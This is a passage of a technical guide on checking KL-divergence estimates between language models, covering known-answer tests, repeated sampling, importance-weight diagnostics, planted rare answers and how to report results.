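The rare behaviour from the start of the section would be too small to notice on this scale. Its true KL is 0.0128 nats, which is 0.00002 bits per byte when spread over a 972-byte answer. That is nearly 600 times smaller than the median difference between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart late in training.

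## How can an estimate be checked?

A few checks that need little compute catch most errors in a KL estimate, but none can rule out a difference between the models that is too rare to appear in the sample. A sensible first check is to run the estimator on pairs of models whose KL is already known, because a bug in the code would invalidate every later check.

### Known answers

A known-answer test runs the estimator on two models whose KL an exact algorithm can compute. The one-letter automata from the section on exact computation are enough to find many bugs. At each step, p writes "a" with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1, while q uses 0.6 and 0.4. The true KL(p||q) is 2.26 nats, and common mistakes give recognisably different numbers:

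| Mistake | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.26 |
| Leaving out the probability of stopping | 3.65 |
| Cutting strings off after ten steps | 1.47 |
| Using base-2 logarithms | 3.26 |
| Estimating KL(q\|\|p) instead | 0.78 |

The log-ratio has a standard deviation of 3.85 nats per string here, so the k1 estimate from 10,000 strings has a standard error of about 0.04 nats, which is small enough to distinguish these cases.

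The test should then move to pairs with about the same KL and output length as the real pair, because the noise depends on both. Larger automata work, as do small n-gram models, which predict each symbol from the previous n − 1. To make the test more realistic, a developer can fit an automaton to each of the real models. *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata* (2019) looks for the automaton with the smallest KL from a given model.

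In some studies, only one of the two distributions is a neural network. Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, generated 2,100 random automata and trained about 15,000 neural language models on strings sampled from them. They computed each automaton's entropy exactly but had to estimate the cross-entropy from test strings, so only one of the two terms in the KL divergence was exact.

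Using the exact entropy can make the estimate worse. k1 computes log p(x) and log q(x) on the same string, so an unusually long string lowers both, and most of the effect cancels. Replacing one of them with its exact average removes this cancellation. If q writes "a" with probability 0.89 instead of 0.6, the true KL is only 0.0052 nats. With 5,000 strings, the standard error is 0.0015 for k1 and 0.016 for the version with the exact entropy, which is about three times the KL.

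The exact KL is also known in some tests with real language models. A model's KL from itself is zero, so running two copies through the same software as the real comparison shows how much of an estimate could be numerical noise. For example, if rounding gives the log-ratios a standard deviation of 0.1, k3 returns about 0.005 nats for identical models. If the second model instead differs from the first only in its probabilities for the first token, the exact KL is a sum over the vocabulary.

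An estimator can pass all these tests and still fail on the real pair if the real log-ratios have a heavier tail than those in the tests. In the previous section, a behaviour went from one answer in a billion in one model to one in 1,000 in the other, and two random automata are unlikely to differ in that way.

### Repeating the estimate

The next step is to run the estimator on the real pair several times with fresh samples, then repeat this with larger samples. The spread of the results should roughly match the standard error, and it should halve when the sample size quadruples. If the running average stays flat for a long time and then jumps, a few outputs probably account for much of the KL.

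The standard error from a single sample is too small when the sample contains too little of the tail. *Pareto diagnostics*, a guide from the statistical software project Stan, shows this with 4,000 draws from a distribution with infinite variance. The usual formula still gives a standard error of 0.13, because a finite sample always has finite variance.

If some type of output never appears in M independent samples, its probability is below about 3/M with 95% confidence, so the most it could plausibly add to the KL is about 3/M times its log-ratio. After 10,000 samples, an unseen type of output with a log-ratio of 40 nats could still add 0.012 nats, and one with a log-ratio of 1,000 nats could add 0.3. Splitting the samples into repeated runs doesn't lower this limit, since twenty runs of 500 are as likely to miss that type of output as one run of 10,000.

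Comparing estimators can reveal other mistakes. k1 and the Rao-Blackwellized estimator are both unbiased, so the difference between them, computed output by output, should average zero. It won't if the code samples from one distribution but computes probabilities from another. Suppose the code flips the 90% coin at temperature 0.75, which makes it land heads 95% of the time, but computes probabilities at temperature 1. k1 then averages 0.315 nats against the 60% coin, while the Rao-Blackwellized estimate is still 0.226. But the two estimators will agree on a wrong answer if they use the same unrepresentative prompts or miss the same rare prefixes.

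### The average of q/p

The k3 estimate minus the k1 estimate equals the sample average of q(x)/p(x) minus 1. If p can produce everything that q can, the true average of this ratio is exactly 1, so comparing the two estimates is the same as the unit-mean test, which checks whether the sample average is close to 1.

An average well below 1 means that the sample lacks outputs that make up a large share of q's probability. If the shortfall shrinks as the sample grows, p produces those outputs but only rarely. If it persists, p may be unable to produce them, for instance because it samples from only its top tokens. The code may also be computing q's probabilities wrongly. These cases can be hard to tell apart even with a large sample. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) describes a simulation in which estimates of an average whose true value was 1 still made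 big jumps after 100,000 draws.

A shortfall is a reason to distrust k3, or any attempt to reweight p's samples to represent q, but k1 may still be accurate. For 100 flips of the 90% and 60% coins, the KL is 22.6 nats. With 1,000 samples the average of q/p is usually below 0.001, yet k1 has a standard error of only 0.17 nats.

Passing the test is no evidence that the sample includes behaviours that are rare under p and far rarer under q. In the example from the previous section, q/p is about 1.001 for every ordinary answer. If the sample misses the harmful behaviour, the average is about 1.001 instead of 1, a difference too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

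The same property of q/p limits how negative a k1 estimate can be by chance. The product of q/p over M independent samples also averages at most 1, so the probability that k1 is −a or lower is at most e^(−aM). An estimate of −0.001 nats from 500 samples could easily be chance, but the same estimate from 100,000 samples would almost certainly mean something is wrong.

Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) report several negative KL estimates in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, which measured how well transformers and simpler models learned random n-gram models. They estimated both entropy and cross-entropy from 30,000 test strings because computing the exact entropy would have taken around 10^18 steps for the largest of the unrestricted n-gram models. One average over five n-gram models was −1.00 nats per string. They attribute the negative values to approximation error,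 but random sampling alone would produce a value that low with probability at most e^(−30,000).

The choice of test strings may explain the negative estimate. To keep the training and test sets separate, Svete and colleagues removed from each set any string they had reserved for the other. The remaining strings were no longer independent draws from the n-gram model, and a network trained on similarly filtered strings could fit them better than the n-gram model does. Learned probabilities that add up to more than 1 could also produce a negative estimate.

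### Effective sample size and the tail index

When training code reuses samples from another model and reweights them, a few heavy outputs can dominate the average. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative. With the weights w scaled to add up to 1, it is

$$S_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the importance weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 1,000 for 1,000 equal weights. If one output has half the total weight and the other 999 share the rest equally, it is about 4. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) suggests using the exponential of the weights' entropy when their variance may be infinite. That formula gives about 63 for the same unequal weights, so a report should state which formula it uses. A low value by either formula is a clear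 warning, but a high value is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable, since the sample may have missed the outputs with large weights.

The tail index k measures how slowly the tail falls off. Vehtari and colleagues estimate it by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest ratios in a sample of size S, using S/5 or 3√S of them, whichever is fewer. For S = 1,000, that is 95 ratios. The fit gives an estimate k̂. If k is positive, the chance of a ratio above t eventually falls like t^(−1/k), so the variance is infinite when k is at least 1/2 and the mean is infinite when k is at least 1.

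Vehtari and colleagues found that estimates were very stable when k̂ was below 1/3 and unreliable when it was above 0.7. Between 0.5 and 0.7, replacing the largest ratios with values from the fitted curve still gave useful results, because it adds a little bias but makes the variance finite. The error shrinks more slowly in this range as samples are added. By Stan's calculation, halving the error when k̂ is 0.69 takes about ten times as many samples, instead of the usual four times as many.

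The current threshold also depends on the sample size. According to the loo package's *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)*, the smoothed estimate and its standard error are reliable if

$$\hat k<\min\!\Big(1-\frac{1}{\log_{10}S},\;0.7\Big).$$

The limit is 0.5 for 100 samples, 0.62 for 400 and 0.67 for 1,000, and it reaches 0.7 at about 2,200.

The index must be computed from the quantity that the estimator averages: the log-ratios for k1, q/p for k3, and the weights times the log-ratios for reused samples. This choice can change whether the estimate passes the check. For example, if p and q are Gaussians with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the tail index of q/p is 0.75, so k3 should fail. The log-ratio grows only with the square of x, so its tail is light and k1 should pass.

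The fitted index, k̂, describes only the part of the tail that has been sampled so far. In one simulation by Vehtari and colleagues, it was 0.64 with 100 draws and fell to −0.28 as the sample grew. It can also rise when a few extreme outputs first appear, and it can't account for a behaviour that never appears in the sample.

### Planted differences

A planted difference tests whether the estimate would register a particular change. One way to plant one requires no training. Pick a fixed answer that p almost never gives, and define a new model p′ that returns it with probability r and otherwise answers as p does. Because all other answers keep their proportions, the two-group inequality from the previous section becomes an equality and gives the exact KL. For r = 0.001 and an answer with a log-probability of −40 under p, KL(p′||p) is 0.032 nats. The developer then runs the whole procedure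 many times on p′ and p and counts how often the planted answer shows up in the estimate. The count should match the chance that the sample contains it:

| Planted rate | 500 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 10% |

If the answer shows up in the estimate less often than this, some step is discarding it, such as a filter, a length limit or a top-k sum. If the rates match, the table shows which changes are too rare to detect with the chosen sample size.

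Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, controlled how often events occur in training data to study how well neural networks learn automata. Their sampler produces a set of strings in which an event, such as a particular symbol, occurs exactly N times in total. Each transition of the automaton carries a list of weights, one for each possible number of occurrences. The sampler uses these lists to choose how many occurrences each string will have, then draws each string to match. Sampling normally until a set had the right total would take exponentially longer as that total moved away from its usual value.

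One study found that the relationship between an event's rate and the networks' error depended on whether the rate was set deliberately or left to chance. In sets sampled normally from different 50-state automata, the error on a symbol first rose as the symbol became more common, peaking near 250 occurrences. When the sampler fixed the number of occurrences, the error fell as the number grew. The first comparison was distorted because automata that rarely produced the symbol happened to be easier to learn. A developer testing an estimator should therefore vary the planted rate within one pair of models, instead of comparing pairs that happen to differ in how often they show the behaviour.

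Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also point out that a network can miss the planted event and still have a low overall KL, so they split the KL into contributions from each state, symbol or transition. The chain rule allows a similar split for language models, for example by type of prompt, which keeps a large change on medical questions from being hidden by the average over all prompts. Labelling the types is harder for natural language, where the categories are only approximate.

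A planted test covers only the kind of change the developer planted. A procedure that detects a fixed sentence may still miss a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, unless the test prompts include that phrase.

### What to report

Two KL values are comparable only if they refer to the same quantity. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) tests networks on random automata and reports KL per symbol, while Svete and colleagues report it per string. Strings in the latter study average about 40 symbols, so 0.1 nats per symbol would be about 4 nats per string. Comparisons also depend on length limits. Borenstein and colleagues cut strings off at 256 symbols and excluded the half of their automata with the longest expected strings, so their results don't cover sources that typically produce long strings.

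Suppose a developer writes, "Fine-tuning barely changed the model (KL = 0.01)." A reader can't tell which model came first, whether the value is per token or per answer, or where the prefixes came from. A version that someone else could check might read:

> KL(fine-tuned || reference) was 0.80 nats per answer (standard error 0.06), or 0.010 per token. We used 1,000 prompts from our public test set and sampled four answers to each from the fine-tuned model, at temperature 1 with no top-k limit. Answers averaged 80 tokens, and 2% reached the 512-token limit. We used the Rao-Blackwellized estimator with the full vocabulary. The median prompt had a KL of 0.4 nats, and 1% of prompts had more than 7 nats. A planted answer with a rate of 1 in 1,000 registered in all 20 runs, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 registered in 1 of 20.

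The standard error should be calculated from the 1,000 prompt averages, not from 4,000 answers treated as independent. If the true KL varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, and estimates from single answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the correct standard error is 0.057 nats, but treating the answers as independent gives 0.040. Extra answers to the same prompts reduce only the variation within prompts, so a developer who wants a more precise average will eventually need more prompts.
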